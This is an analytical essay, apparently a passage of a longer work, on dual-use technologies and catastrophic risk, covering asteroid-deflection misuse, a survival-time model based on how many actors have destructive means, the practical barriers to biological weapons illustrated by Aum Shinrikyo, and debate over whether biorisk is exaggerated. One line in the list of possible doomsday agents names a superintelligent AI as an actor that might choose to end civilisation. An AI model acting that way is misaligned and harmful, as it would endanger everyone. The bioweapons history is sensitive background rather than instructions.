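The "easy nukes" are imaginary, but asteroid deflection is a real technology whose good and bad uses are almost the same action. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth, a spacecraft could give it a small push years in advance so that it missed. A push could also make a harmless asteroid hit. In *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions* (1994), the astronomer Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro, who studied asteroids at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, argued that this made it unwise to develop the technology before anyone needed it. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* traces the worry to the aerospace writer Dandridge Cole in the early 1960s.

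Sagan and Ostro thought that steering an asteroid towards Earth was harder than steering one away, but not by orders of magnitude. An attacker would have to wait for a suitable asteroid to come close enough. Astronomers then knew of about 100 near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, and roughly one of these would be suitable each century. But there were an estimated 2,000 in all, so if a survey found them all, an attacker would have a suitable one about every five years.

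The natural risk from large asteroids is small. Byers and Boley (2023), in *Planetary Defence*, estimate that asteroids more than a kilometre wide hit Earth about once every 500,000 years, a chance of 1 in 5,000 per century. Sagan and Ostro used the same odds and guessed that such an impact might kill 1.5 billion people.

The comparison with misuse takes one line of algebra. Let *n* be the natural chance of a large impact per century, *e* the share of those impacts that deflection would prevent, and *m* the chance per century that somebody uses deflection to *cause* one, deliberately or by accident. If all the impacts are equally bad, the technology adds to the total risk whenever

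*m* > *e* × *n*

Even deflection that always worked (*e* = 1) would do more harm than good if the chance of misuse were above 1 in 5,000 per century, or about 1 in 500,000 per year. If it worked half the time, the limit would be 1 in 10,000 per century. Sagan and Ostro described the annual probability of misuse as "unknown but probably much higher" than that of a natural impact. They pointed out that madmen sometimes come to power in modern states, and that in 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of what Germans themselves needed to survive.

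They concluded that the survey should come first and deflection later, because a survey would probably give decades of warning, enough time to develop deflection after finding a threat. Byers and Boley report that astronomers have since found well over 90% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre, and none of the known ones is on course to hit Earth this century. The remaining risk comes from the few still undiscovered, so it is below 1 in 50,000 per century. The chance of misuse would have to be lower still for deflection to be worth having, which strengthens the case for waiting. However, the survey also gives a would-be attacker a list of asteroids to try to redirect towards Earth.

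Deflection has more to offer against smaller asteroids, because astronomers have found only about 30% of those between 140 metres and a kilometre wide. Byers and Boley expect an asteroid wider than 140 metres, which could devastate a whole region, to hit about once every 30,000 years, or 1 in 300 per century. Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, find such an impact more likely than lightning striking any particular person. But the break-even chance of misuse rises to 1 in 300 only if an attacker would use an asteroid of the same size, and one who wanted to kill as many people as possible would look for a larger one. Comets are another exception, because some would arrive with only a few months' warning. Sagan and Ostro thought these might make up as much as a quarter of the serious hazard, but that a defence against them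 was probably unaffordable.

Founders Pledge, which advises philanthropists, raises several good objections to the idea of asteroid weapons. Deflecting an asteroid away from Earth takes much less precision than aiming one at it, because Earth is a tiny target. An asteroid would take months or longer to arrive, everyone could see it coming, and the defenders could use the same technology to push it off course again. The impact would also hurt the attacker's own country. And any group that could move a large asteroid could build a simpler weapon of mass destruction for far less money.

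The last objection also affects the algebra, because *m* should include only disasters that would not otherwise have happened. A doomsday cult that chose an asteroid over a germ might not add to the total. On the other hand, Founders Pledge concedes that armies sometimes pursue weapons with little military value, such as the Soviet Union's strategic biological weapons. Accidents matter too. Universe Today's *One Wrong Hit Could Send an Asteroid on a Collision Course* describes gravitational keyholes, small regions of space where a planet's gravity can bend an asteroid's path so that it hits Earth on a later pass. Rahil Makadia's team has mapped the safest spots to strike an asteroid so that a well-meant push doesn't send it through one.

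The objections make a convincing case that the threat is probably small. Few organisations can move an asteroid, and the defenders have the advantage, so the premises about varied users and weak defence only barely hold. But the dilemma remains, because the break-even chance of misuse is only 1 in 50,000 per century. Although misuse is clearly unlikely, showing that its chance is below that level is probably impossible. The question was still unresolved in 2022, when NASA's DART mission successfully tested deflection on a real asteroid.

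### Are the most useful technologies the most dangerous?

Vaccines are a counterexample to von Neumann's view that the more useful a technique could be, the more it could destabilise the world. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it, so few inventions have done more good. But a terrorist who stole a warehouse of measles vaccine could do almost no harm with it.

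A technology can be useful without being powerful. A vaccine is useful because health workers repeat a small, specific effect billions of times. Each dose protects one person and, through them, perhaps a few others. Someone who wanted to do harm on the same scale with a vaccine would also have to reach people one at a time. Nuclear fission, by contrast, can release a huge amount of energy in a single use, and von Neumann's claim applies to techniques of that kind.

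The oral polio vaccine is riskier than most vaccines because it contains a live, weakened virus that can copy itself and pass from person to person. In places where too few people are immune, the virus has occasionally regained the ability to cause paralysis and started outbreaks. The vaccine's benefits still far exceed this harm.

Nielsen's view that benefits and threats go together is about understanding, not products, so vaccines don't refute it. The research behind a vaccine could help an attacker even though the finished vaccine would not. His historical example is quantum mechanics, which helped to produce semiconductors, much of modern molecular biology, and nuclear weapons. Nielsen argues that humanity could not have had the benefits without the weapons.

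The link between usefulness and danger is strong for basic knowledge, but it weakens with each step towards a product, because people can choose which products to build. Nobody could have learned quantum mechanics in a form that worked only for transistors, so the possibility of the atomic bomb came with the theory. Building the bomb took a separate decision and the Manhattan Project, which cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars. A government that understood the physics could have built computers and no bombs. Bostrom relies on this when he recommends developing "predominantly protective" technologies, such as outbreak monitoring and air filters, ahead of dangerous ones. The choice matters less if the last steps are cheap and easy, since somebody else can then take them.

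## How fast does the risk grow as more people gain the means?

The argument about powerful dual-use technologies implies that somebody will eventually do enormous harm, but not when. Even a rough estimate of the date requires knowing how many people have the means and how often such people would use them. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos (2019) built a model from these two numbers alone.

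Sotos wanted to explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. The Drake equation estimates how many civilisations in the galaxy humans might detect, based partly on how long such civilisations last. Sotos thought biotechnology might keep that time short, but the mathematics does not depend on aliens or biology.

Let *E* be the number of actors with the means to end civilisation, and *P* the chance that any one of them uses it in a given year. An actor can be a person, a group or a government. The chance of survival follows in three steps:

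1. One actor gets through a year without using the technology with probability 1 − *P*.
2. If the actors behave independently, all *E* of them get through the year with probability (1 − *P*)^*E*.
3. They all get through *y* years in a row with probability (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*).

The median survival time is the point by which half of a large set of identical civilisations would have ended. To find it, set the expression in step 3 equal to one half and solve for *y*. When *P* is small, the answer is very close to

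*y* ≈ 0.7 / (*EP*)

where 0.7 is the natural logarithm of 2, rounded up slightly. The product *EP* is roughly the chance that somebody uses the technology in a given year. So if the number of actors doubles, the yearly risk doubles and the median survival time halves. The *mean* survival time is longer, about 1/(*EP*), because a few lucky civilisations last a very long time.

Suppose two rival governments have the means to end civilisation, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of using them in any year. *EP* is then 0.002, and the median survival time is about 350 years. Now suppose 180,000 people have the means, each with a yearly chance of one in ten million. Each person is ten thousand times less likely than either government to use them, but there are ninety thousand times as many people as governments, so *EP* rises to 0.018 and the median falls to about 39 years.

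The next table keeps *P* at one in ten million and changes only the number of people.

| People with the means | Average time between uses | Median survival | Chance of surviving 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 years | 6,900 years | 99% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 years | 690 years | 90% |
| 100,000 | 100 years | 69 years | 37% |
| 180,000 | 56 years | 39 years | 17% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 years | 7 years | 0.005% |

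The yearly risk grows steadily with the number of people, but the chance of surviving a century falls unevenly. The first tenfold increase in the table lowers that chance by 9 percentage points, and the next lowers it by 53. A society that came to no harm as the number grew from 1,000 to 10,000 would have learned very little about what to expect at 100,000.

### Who has the means?

Sotos estimated *E* from the number of people who had written papers on genetic techniques listed in PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical research. Using this estimate, he found a median survival time of decades to centuries, even with optimistic values for *P*.

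Authors are easy to count, and their number tracks how widely a set of skills has spread, but it is a weak proxy for how many people could end civilisation. A paper on a genetic technique may have a dozen authors, including the statistician and the doctor who supplied the samples. Most of the techniques are routine, and somebody who uses one every day may know nothing about how diseases spread. The count also leaves out people who have the skills but don't publish, such as company scientists, technicians and anybody in a secret weapons programme.

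The larger problem is that the number of people who could end civilisation with a germ today may be zero. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, point out that no existing disease combines the worst known levels of transmissibility, lethality, resistance to treatment and global reach, although separate diseases show that each is possible. If the number is zero, the 39 years would begin only if ordinary genetic skills became enough to cause such a catastrophe.

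A newer estimate, in Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), is based on education instead of authorship. Righetti started with about 150,000 people worldwide who have a doctorate in laboratory biology, 20 million science graduates and 200 million others, all with enough money to try. He then estimated what share of each group could make a known virus and overcome the practical obstacles outside a laboratory, which gave a total of about 89,000 people, with a 90% range from 23,000 to 405,000.

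That range includes Sotos's 180,000, but the people it counts could do much less harm. Righetti's central estimate is that an epidemic started by one of them would kill 2.5 million people, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. Even 10 million is little more than 0.1 per cent of humanity. The two estimates of *E* agree fairly well only because neither depends much on how bad the outcome would be.

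Sotos's illustrative value for *P*, one in ten million a year, is better supported than his value for *E*. It falls between Righetti's estimates of the share of people who would try to make such a virus in a given year, which are about 3 in ten million for the biologists and 1 in a hundred million for the general public. Over a forty-year career it adds up to four in a million, which is close to Bostrom's guess that more than one person in a million would destroy civilisation if they could. All these figures are judgements about very rare people. Righetti's are for attempts to cause an epidemic, and more people might try that than would try to end civilisation.

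### Attempts that fail

Sotos's formula assumes that every use of the technology succeeds. Adding a success rate *s* changes the yearly risk from *EP* to *EPs*. If one attempt in a hundred succeeded, the median survival time in the 180,000-person case would be about 3,900 years instead of 39. Better vaccines or disease monitoring would lower *s*.

The success rate also determines which actors matter most. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, compared the biological risk from the many people with few resources to the risk from the few actors with a great deal of power. They treated an attack as a chain of steps that must all succeed. They found that if an attack happened, the culprit would probably be a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But as the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely culprits.

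In a simplified example, one government programme has a 90% chance of completing each step, and a thousand amateurs each have a 30% chance. All of them are equally likely to try.

| Steps needed | Programme succeeds | Each amateur succeeds | Expected successes among 1,000 amateurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 0.0006% | 0.006 |
| 3 | 73% | 2.7% | 27 |

With ten steps, the programme is about sixty times as likely as all the amateurs together to be the source of an attack. With three steps, the amateurs together are nearly forty times as likely as the programme, even though the number of people, their skill and their malice have not changed. A tool that removes steps can therefore increase the risk much faster than one that only brings in more people, and counting the tool's owners would not show this.

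### Actors who differ or act together

*P* varies from person to person. If the average stays the same, this variation lowers the chance of survival, but only slightly. Two people who each have a 10% chance of causing disaster will both avoid it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). If one has a 20% chance and the other none, the figure is 80%. When the probabilities are very small, the effect almost disappears. Even if a single person accounted for the whole yearly risk of 0.018, the chance of surviving a century would fall only from 16.5% to 16.3%.

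Risk grows in proportion to the number of people who have the means only if newcomers are as dangerous, on average, as those before them, and they may not be. In Righetti's model, biologists with doctorates are a minority of the people who could make a virus, but they account for about two-thirds of the expected attempts, because he thinks they are much more likely to try. If AI coaching raised the number of capable people elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, the yearly chance of an epidemic in his model would rise only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%, because most of the newcomers would have no doctorate in biology.

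The assumption that people act independently is less realistic. A war might lead several governments to use their weapons in the same month, and one well-publicised attack might inspire others. If the average *P* is fixed, such clustering improves the odds of survival, because a second catastrophe in the same year makes no difference once the first has ended civilisation. In the extreme case, all 180,000 people would act together or not at all, and the yearly risk would be one in ten million instead of 0.018. But imitation usually raises the average too, because it leads people to attack who otherwise would not have. For smaller attacks, which civilisation can survive one at a time, clustering is clearly harmful.

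### A rate that changes

A constant *E* is hard to defend when the worry is that more people are gaining the means. Suppose 1,000 people have the means now, with *P* at one in ten million. If that number never changed, the median survival time would be 6,900 years. If it doubled every ten years, the median would be 89 years. The growth rate matters far more than the starting number, since starting with 2,000 people instead of 1,000 would shorten that 89-year median by only about a decade.

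Rates can also fall, but Sotos's calculation keeps the rate constant, so the number of surviving civilisations halves with each median survival time. After 80 of these periods, only one civilisation in 10^24 (a trillion trillion) would be left. He offered this as a solution to the *Fermi paradox*, the puzzle that the galaxy seems empty although it has had ample time and space to produce civilisations. The economist Robin Hanson had proposed that some "Great Filter" stops nearly all life from spreading between the stars, and on Sotos's account biotechnology could be that filter.

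This conclusion holds only if the rate stays high almost forever. If *EP* started at 0.018 and then halved every twenty years, because of better safeguards or calmer politics, the total risk over all future time would be finite, and about 60% of civilisations would never destroy themselves. That would leave far too many survivors for self-destruction to explain an empty galaxy. A civilisation might not reduce its risk that fast. Still, people respond to near misses and smaller disasters, and a model with a constant *P* assumes that they learn nothing from them for thousands of years.

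### Uncertainty about the rate

Nobody knows *P*, and putting a best guess into the formula gives the wrong answer for long periods, even when the guess is right on average.

If *EP* is known to be 0.018, the chance of surviving 100 years is 17%. If *P* is instead equally likely to be zero or double its original value, its average is unchanged, but the chance of survival rises to 51%. This is the average of 100%, the chance if *P* is zero, and just under 3%, the chance if *P* is doubled.

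The expected chance of survival triples, although nobody has made the world safer. This is because doubling an already high risk does limited extra damage, since most of those civilisations were going to end anyway, while removing the risk saves all of them. The uncertainty has to be about something the actors *share*, such as whether the technology can end civilisation at all, because uncertainty about which of the 180,000 people are dangerous makes almost no difference. The effect also takes time to appear, and in the first year the risk is 1.8% in both versions.

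Uncertainty is a reason to worry less about very high estimates of risk but more about very low ones. Millett and Snyder-Beattie argue that when a catastrophe looks extremely unlikely, greater uncertainty typically means more risk. This is compatible with the calculation above, which keeps the average rate the same as the uncertainty grows, because they are considering a low best guess that could be badly wrong. If a calculation gives a yearly risk of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the calculation is mistaken and the true figure is one in a thousand, the average is about eleven in a million. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility of a mistake.

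### Other estimates

Cooper (2013) made much the same argument six years before Sotos, in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*. Cooper argued that any species able to build rockets will almost immediately use the same computers to work out its own genetic chemistry, and that some individual will then design a germ that kills everyone. But this argument is compatible with very different dates for the catastrophe.

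With 180,000 people and a *P* of one in ten million, the mean survival time is 56 years. If *P* were one in 1.4 billion, the mean would be about 8,000 years, and the chance of surviving the next century would be 99%. Two people who accept the same account of how civilisation ends can therefore disagree about whether it is a problem for this century if they assume different values of *P*.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the risk of human extinction from engineered disease in three ways, none of which involves counting the people who have the means.

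The first was an informal survey of participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk. Their median estimate was a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.05% for a natural one. Millett and Snyder-Beattie warn that these answers were probably subjective and unreliable. People who attend a conference on catastrophe may also be more worried than other experts.

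The second method started from research on germs that could cause a pandemic. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific had estimated a yearly chance of between 0.002% and 0.1% that an accident in such research in the United States would start a global pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four, assuming that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States. They also assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to extinction or permanent collapse. This gave a yearly risk of between 1.6 and 80 in a hundred million. They call the one-in-10,000 figure somewhat arbitrary, and using one in 100 instead would make the result a hundred times as large.

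The third method extrapolated from past violence. Deaths from terrorism and war roughly follow a *power law*, meaning that events become rarer by the same factor with each tenfold increase in deaths. Earlier research suggested a factor of about three for chemical and biological terrorism. At that rate, about 14 attacks in a million would kill more than 5 billion people. Assuming one attack a year and a 10% chance that such a disaster ends in extinction, the yearly risk is 1.4 in a million. The frequency of wars falls a little more slowly as deaths rise. Assuming a new war every two years, a 10% chance that biological weapons cause the worst losses and the same 10% chance of extinction, the yearly risk from war is 0.5 in a million.

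| Estimate | Outcome | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sotos, with 180,000 actors and *P* of one in ten million | End of civilisation | 1 in 56 |
| Righetti | Epidemic that kills at least 10,000 | 1 in 670 |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, survey | Human extinction | About 1 in 4,600 |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, terrorism | Human extinction | 1 in 700,000 |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, war | Human extinction | 1 in 2 million |
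| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, research | Extinction or permanent collapse | 1 in 1.25 million to 1 in 60 million |

The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of about a million. Some of the gap comes from measuring different outcomes, since civilisation could end without everybody dying, but most of it comes from the inputs. Sotos assumed that the means exist and always work, while the research and terrorism estimates are based on present-day experiments and past attacks, and on the assumption that only a small fraction of the resulting disasters would cause human extinction.

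Millett and Snyder-Beattie's lower figures are probably the better guide to the recent past, but they don't show how fast the risk grows, because they don't account for the number of people capable of an attack. The researchers concede that their historical models leave out what they consider the main source of future risk, technology that makes advanced biological weapons much easier to build. Such technology could lead to more attacks and also make very large attacks less rare compared with small ones. A modest change in how rare large attacks are compared with small ones would matter as much as a big increase in the number of attacks. If each tenfold increase in deaths made an attack 2.5 times rarer instead of about three times rarer, the chance that an attack kills 5 billion people would rise almost tenfold.

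Sotos's formula is more useful for finding how low *P*, the annual chance that any one person with the technology causes a catastrophe, must be for wide access to be tolerable. If 180,000 people have access, a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe for a century requires *P* to be below about one in 170 million. For a million people, the limit is about one in a billion. Calculating these limits doesn't require guessing about human nature, and they apply to accidents as well as attacks. They are far stricter than the standards society normally sets for people who handle dangerous things.

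Experience could not show whether a population met such a limit. Suppose 180,000 people had the means for twenty years and none of them used them. That would happen 98% of the time if *P* were one in 170 million, in which case the world would probably survive the century. It would also happen 70% of the time if *P* were one in ten million, in which case the world probably would not survive the century. Twenty years without any use would therefore be weak evidence for the lower value of *P*.

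## Why have small groups not yet caused a global catastrophe?

No group smaller than a state has ever caused a global catastrophe. In Sotos's formula, either *E* has been close to zero because hardly anybody has had the means, or *P* has been tiny because the people who had the means were very unlikely to use them. The difference matters because a new tool can change people's abilities within a few years, while their motives probably change more slowly.

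### Why biological weapons are hard to make

Most of the evidence about small groups' ability to cause a catastrophe comes from biological weapons. Since the 1980s, American officials have warned that anyone with a pathogen, some ordinary equipment and the right scientific papers could make a biological weapon. Ouagrham-Gormley argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012) that such warnings leave out the hardest part, which is knowing how to use the pathogen, equipment and papers.

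She and a colleague interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists, technicians and managers. For the book she also drew on archives and two years of fieldwork in Kazakhstan, where part of the Soviet programme had been. She compared the two superpowers' programmes with three smaller ones, run by Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. The table gives her figures for what each programme spent and her verdict on what it achieved.

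| Programme | Duration and cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | About 60 years, $35 billion | Bombs filled with several traditional agents, but no weapon based on an engineered germ |
| United States | 27 years, $700 million | A small arsenal that never met the armed forces' needs |
| Iraq | 20 years, over $80 million in the last five | Bombs that would have destroyed most of their own contents |
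| South Africa | 12 years, over $30 million | Poisons for assassinations |
| Aum Shinrikyo | 6 years, about $10 million | Nothing that worked |

Lack of money explains surprisingly little of why small groups have not yet caused a global catastrophe. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* found that the Soviet Union started its biological weapons program twenty years before the United States and spent about fifty times as much in total, yet by the 1960s the two programs had achieved about the same results.

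Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's main explanation is *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people learn by doing and from colleagues, and that written instructions don't convey. In the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she gives an example from physics. Soviet researchers reported measurements of sapphire so good that Western scientists suspected them of making the numbers up. After the Cold War, a Russian visitor showed a British laboratory the trick, which was to grease the thread holding the sapphire with oil from human skin instead of animal fat. Even after watching this, the British team needed about a year to get the same results.

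Living things are harder to work with than inert materials such as sapphire, because they change and react to small differences in their surroundings. A researcher from Belgium spent a year in New York learning a standard way to prepare cells and succeeded there, but then failed at home, possibly because the water was different. Skill with one germ also carries over poorly to another, so a group that fails with anthrax and switches to plague has to learn most of the work again. When the Soviet Union opened a new virus laboratory in the 1970s, it hired leading virologists and had experienced weapons scientists train them, but the virologists still needed about five years. Veterans of the American programme, which started from nothing, said they took about two decades to understand their germs well enough.

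No single person can learn all of this, so specialists have to share what they know, and secrecy makes sharing much harder. A group hiding from the police has to split up the work and stop its members from talking to one another, which is how they would normally pass on their skills. It also tends to promote people it trusts over people with more skill. Iraq replaced competent scientists with loyal ones, and South Africa put a dentist in charge of one of its facilities. Staff in the Soviet programme, which continued secretly after the country signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, sometimes faked their results.

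People who had done the work often forgot how much they knew. Ouagrham-Gormley asked one former Soviet scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon, and he said of course they could. She then asked him to go through the process stage by stage. At each stage he thought of something else the terrorists would need to know, and by the end he had changed his mind.

Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, mostly praised Ouagrham-Gormley's book. But one of the reviewers, the political scientist Jacques Hymans, objected that causing mass death may be easier than building a military weapon. Armies want a weapon that hits its target, works quickly and spares their own troops, while somebody who only wants mass death needs none of this. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet weapons plant at Sverdlovsk, and Hymans writes that it might have killed tens of thousands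 of people if the wind had been blowing towards the town. Ouagrham-Gormley replied that the leak was an accident with an unfinished agent, and that an agent alone is not a weapon. That is a fair answer about weapons, but an agent can still kill people downwind without being a finished weapon.

Another reviewer, Alexander Montgomery, doubted that we can learn much about engineered germs from the Soviet case. The programme was so badly run that he wondered how it had produced anything useful, and its failure is therefore weak evidence of what a better one could do. The comparison is also less useful for diseases that pass from person to person, because much of the difficulty lay in producing large amounts of an agent and spreading it without destroying it, and those steps would matter less.

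Still, judging by the five cases, an untrained person with a stack of papers very probably could not have made a working biological weapon in the twentieth century. More recent testimony supports this. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience and found their answers more reassuring than the headlines.

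### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum ran the most extensive known biological weapons programme of any non-state group. The cult began as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalypse that only his followers would survive. In 1990 the cult spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won almost no votes. Asahara then set out to bring about the apocalypse.

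*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) examines the cult's weapons work with the help of former insiders, some of them on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that study, describes a group with real resources in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. The head of the biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, another senior member was a doctor, and the cult built its own production plants.

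In 1990 members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed what they hoped was botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison, near two American naval bases, an airport and the Japanese parliament. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities didn't notice. One member reportedly fell into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but had no other ill effects. In 1993 the cult released anthrax bacteria in Tokyo, but they came from a strain used in vaccines. Some birds and pets may have died. Neighbours complained about the smell and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until two years later.

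The cult had more success with chemical weapons than with biological ones. On 20 March 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders (2016) in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led the study of the cult, attributed the difference to tacit knowledge. He said that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

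Bleek thinks several obstacles stood in the cult's way, and others would have stopped it if it had overcome those. But he also blames a lot of bungling and warns that a later group may be less inept. Luck played a part too. In late 1990 the police arrested three of the leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, and the cult, expecting a raid, dismantled its weapons facilities, which the police didn't know existed. Repeated failure didn't discourage the cult, and it returned to biological weapons in 1992.

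The host of Hear This Idea asked Ouagrham-Gormley whether the next group might have better managers. She answered that secrecy would still push it to choose loyalty over competence. That seems right as a tendency, but one exception would be enough for a catastrophe.

Asahara came to suspect that Americans exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time. The warnings may have unintentionally encouraged some groups to pursue such weapons. Eden and colleagues quote al-Qaeda's then deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, as saying that his organisation became interested in them because its enemies kept repeating how easy they were to make.

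### Who would press the button?

People able to cause a global catastrophe would also have to want one, unless they caused it by mistake. To examine motive, Torres imagines a world in which every person has a "doomsday button" and asks who would press it to cause human extinction, which would require wanting everyone else to die and accepting their own death.

Torres found no notable group that was both suicidal and bent on killing everyone. States want to survive. Political terrorists want to change the world, so they need it to go on existing, and even a suicide bomber usually dies for a group that is supposed to survive. Some religious groups have met one of the two conditions. Thirty-nine members of the American cult Heaven's Gate killed themselves in 1997, but they didn't try to kill the rest of humanity. Aum wanted a world war but expected to survive it.

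Torres still sees several kinds of agent who might press such a button, or one that ended civilisation without killing everybody:

- *Idiosyncratic actors* have a private grievance. Torres thinks that the two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 would have pressed it.
- *Ecoterrorists* might want to save other species from humanity. Some, like the "Unabomber" Ted Kaczynski, want only to bring down industrial society.
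- *Religious terrorists* of the apocalyptic sort believe that the world must end before God can save it.
- *Rogue states* have no use for extinction, but one that conquered the world could impose a tyranny that never ended.
- A *superintelligence*, meaning an AI far more capable than people, counts as an agent on Torres's account because it would choose its own actions.

In a later article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Torres (2016) adds *negative utilitarians*, who think the aim of morality is to minimise suffering. The philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that this view seems to recommend destroying humanity, since people who don't exist can't suffer.

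The judgements about particular people are guesses. Wanting to kill one's classmates is not good evidence of wanting to kill everyone on earth. The imaginary button also removes the years of work that a real attempt would take, and a grudge may not last through five years of failed experiments. Philip Egert, another of the book's reviewers, adds that terrorists have quicker options. He gives an example he admits is extreme: Islamic State held the Mosul Dam in Iraq in 2014 and might have drowned half a million people with ordinary explosives. So the test probably overstates how many people are dangerous today, though it would become more realistic if the technology became as easy to use as a button.

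Finding no group that wants human extinction is less reassuring than it sounds, because a group could try to cause a global catastrophe without wanting extinction. For example, a group that expected to survive in a bunker could try to kill a third of humanity without being suicidal. Aum Shinrikyo's plans were roughly of this kind.

Motive doesn't matter for accidents, which Torres calls *error* as opposed to *terror*. Suppose that 500 people out of 10 billion have a doomsday button, and that each has a 1% chance per decade of pressing it by accident. The chance that at least one of them presses it within ten years is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. Torres made these numbers up, and 1% is very high for an accident of that size, but the example shows why screening out bad people would not be enough. Some cases combine terror and error, as when an attacker plans limited harm and misjudges how far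 it will spread.

### Is the biological risk exaggerated?

In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) argues that many people who worry about existential risk overstate biological risks. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates a 1 in 30 chance that an engineered pandemic will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Thorstad reviews Ord's evidence and concludes that none of it supports an estimate that high.

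Ord describes the size of the Soviet programme, with its 9,000 scientists and tons of smallpox, but Thorstad complains that Ord doesn't say how far it fell short. An expert whom Thorstad quotes concluded that the programme never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of even one battle. Ord also lists escapes of germs from laboratories. Thorstad accepts that these happen, but points out that a thousand-page study commissioned by the US government, on experiments that could make germs more dangerous, modelled no outcome worse than 80 million deaths, about 1% of humanity. Ord presents Aum as a group that sought the destruction of humanity, which Thorstad says is false. Bleek's account supports Thorstad, since the cult expected its own members to live.

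This is a strong case against the figure of 1 in 30, but a weaker one for thinking that the risk is tiny. Thorstad says that most leading experts are sceptical, but the few papers he cites are thin evidence of a consensus. In one of them, Catherine Jefferson and colleagues predict that a bioterrorist attack would most likely involve a poor strain and crude methods, and so would kill far fewer people than the usual scenarios suggest. That may well be true of the most likely attack, but the risk of catastrophe depends on how likely the worst attacks are.

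Ord's best reply, in an interview that Thorstad quotes, is that as biotechnology spreads, the pool of people who can use it may grow thousands or millions of times larger, and a larger pool is more likely to include somebody with a very rare motive. Suppose that one person in ten million would try to cause a global catastrophe. The chance that at least one person has both the motive and the ability is 1 in 10,000 if 1,000 people have the ability, and 63% if ten million do. This calculation assumes that the motive is as common among skilled people as among everyone else. It may be rarer because, as Amodei points out, skilled people have more to lose, but the chance still rises with the size of the pool.

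Another reply is that past attempts failed because of the tools available at the time. One reader answered Thorstad that amateur biology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than in 2023, and that nobody could have evidence of this yet. Lynn Eden, who introduced the reviews of *Barriers to Bioweapons*, asked whether its argument would still hold after CRISPR, a precise gene-editing method that appeared when the book was nearly finished.

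Ouagrham-Gormley argues that new tools bring new problems, which take skill to solve. One of her students studied a machine that biologists use every day to copy DNA, and found that it automates only one step. She also notes that scientists are still learning how CRISPR works, ten years after people made alarming predictions about it. She doesn't claim that this will always be so, and says that a technology that made germs behave predictably would worry her. The main dispute now is whether AI can supply the missing skill. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* attributes the disagreement partly to the lack of any real attack to learn from.

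Ord's defenders have shown that the risk could grow a great deal, but not that it will reach 1 in 30. Thorstad is right to ask for the missing steps in their argument. However, the barriers that Ouagrham-Gormley found depend on particular tools and organisations, and they could weaken.

### How much does a clean record prove?

No small group has caused a global catastrophe in the roughly 80 years since the first atomic bombs, but this record alone does not settle whether one could.

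Suppose the chance of such an event was the same every year, and call it *p*. The chance of getting through 80 years without one is (1 − *p*)^80. Statisticians commonly reject a value of *p* at 95% confidence if it would make the observed result less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)^80 equal to 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/80) ≈ 0.037

so the record is compatible with a yearly chance of up to nearly 4%. The next table shows what that would mean.

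| Yearly chance | Chance of 80 years without an event | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 45% | 63% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 98% |

The absence of a catastrophe so far fits the top row better than the bottom row, so it is some evidence that the risk has been low. But it can't rule out a risk so high that a catastrophe within a century would be almost certain. It also doesn't show whether Ord or Thorstad is right, because the chance of no catastrophe would have been 97% if Ord's 1 in 30 had applied to the last 80 years, and 100% if the risk had been zero.

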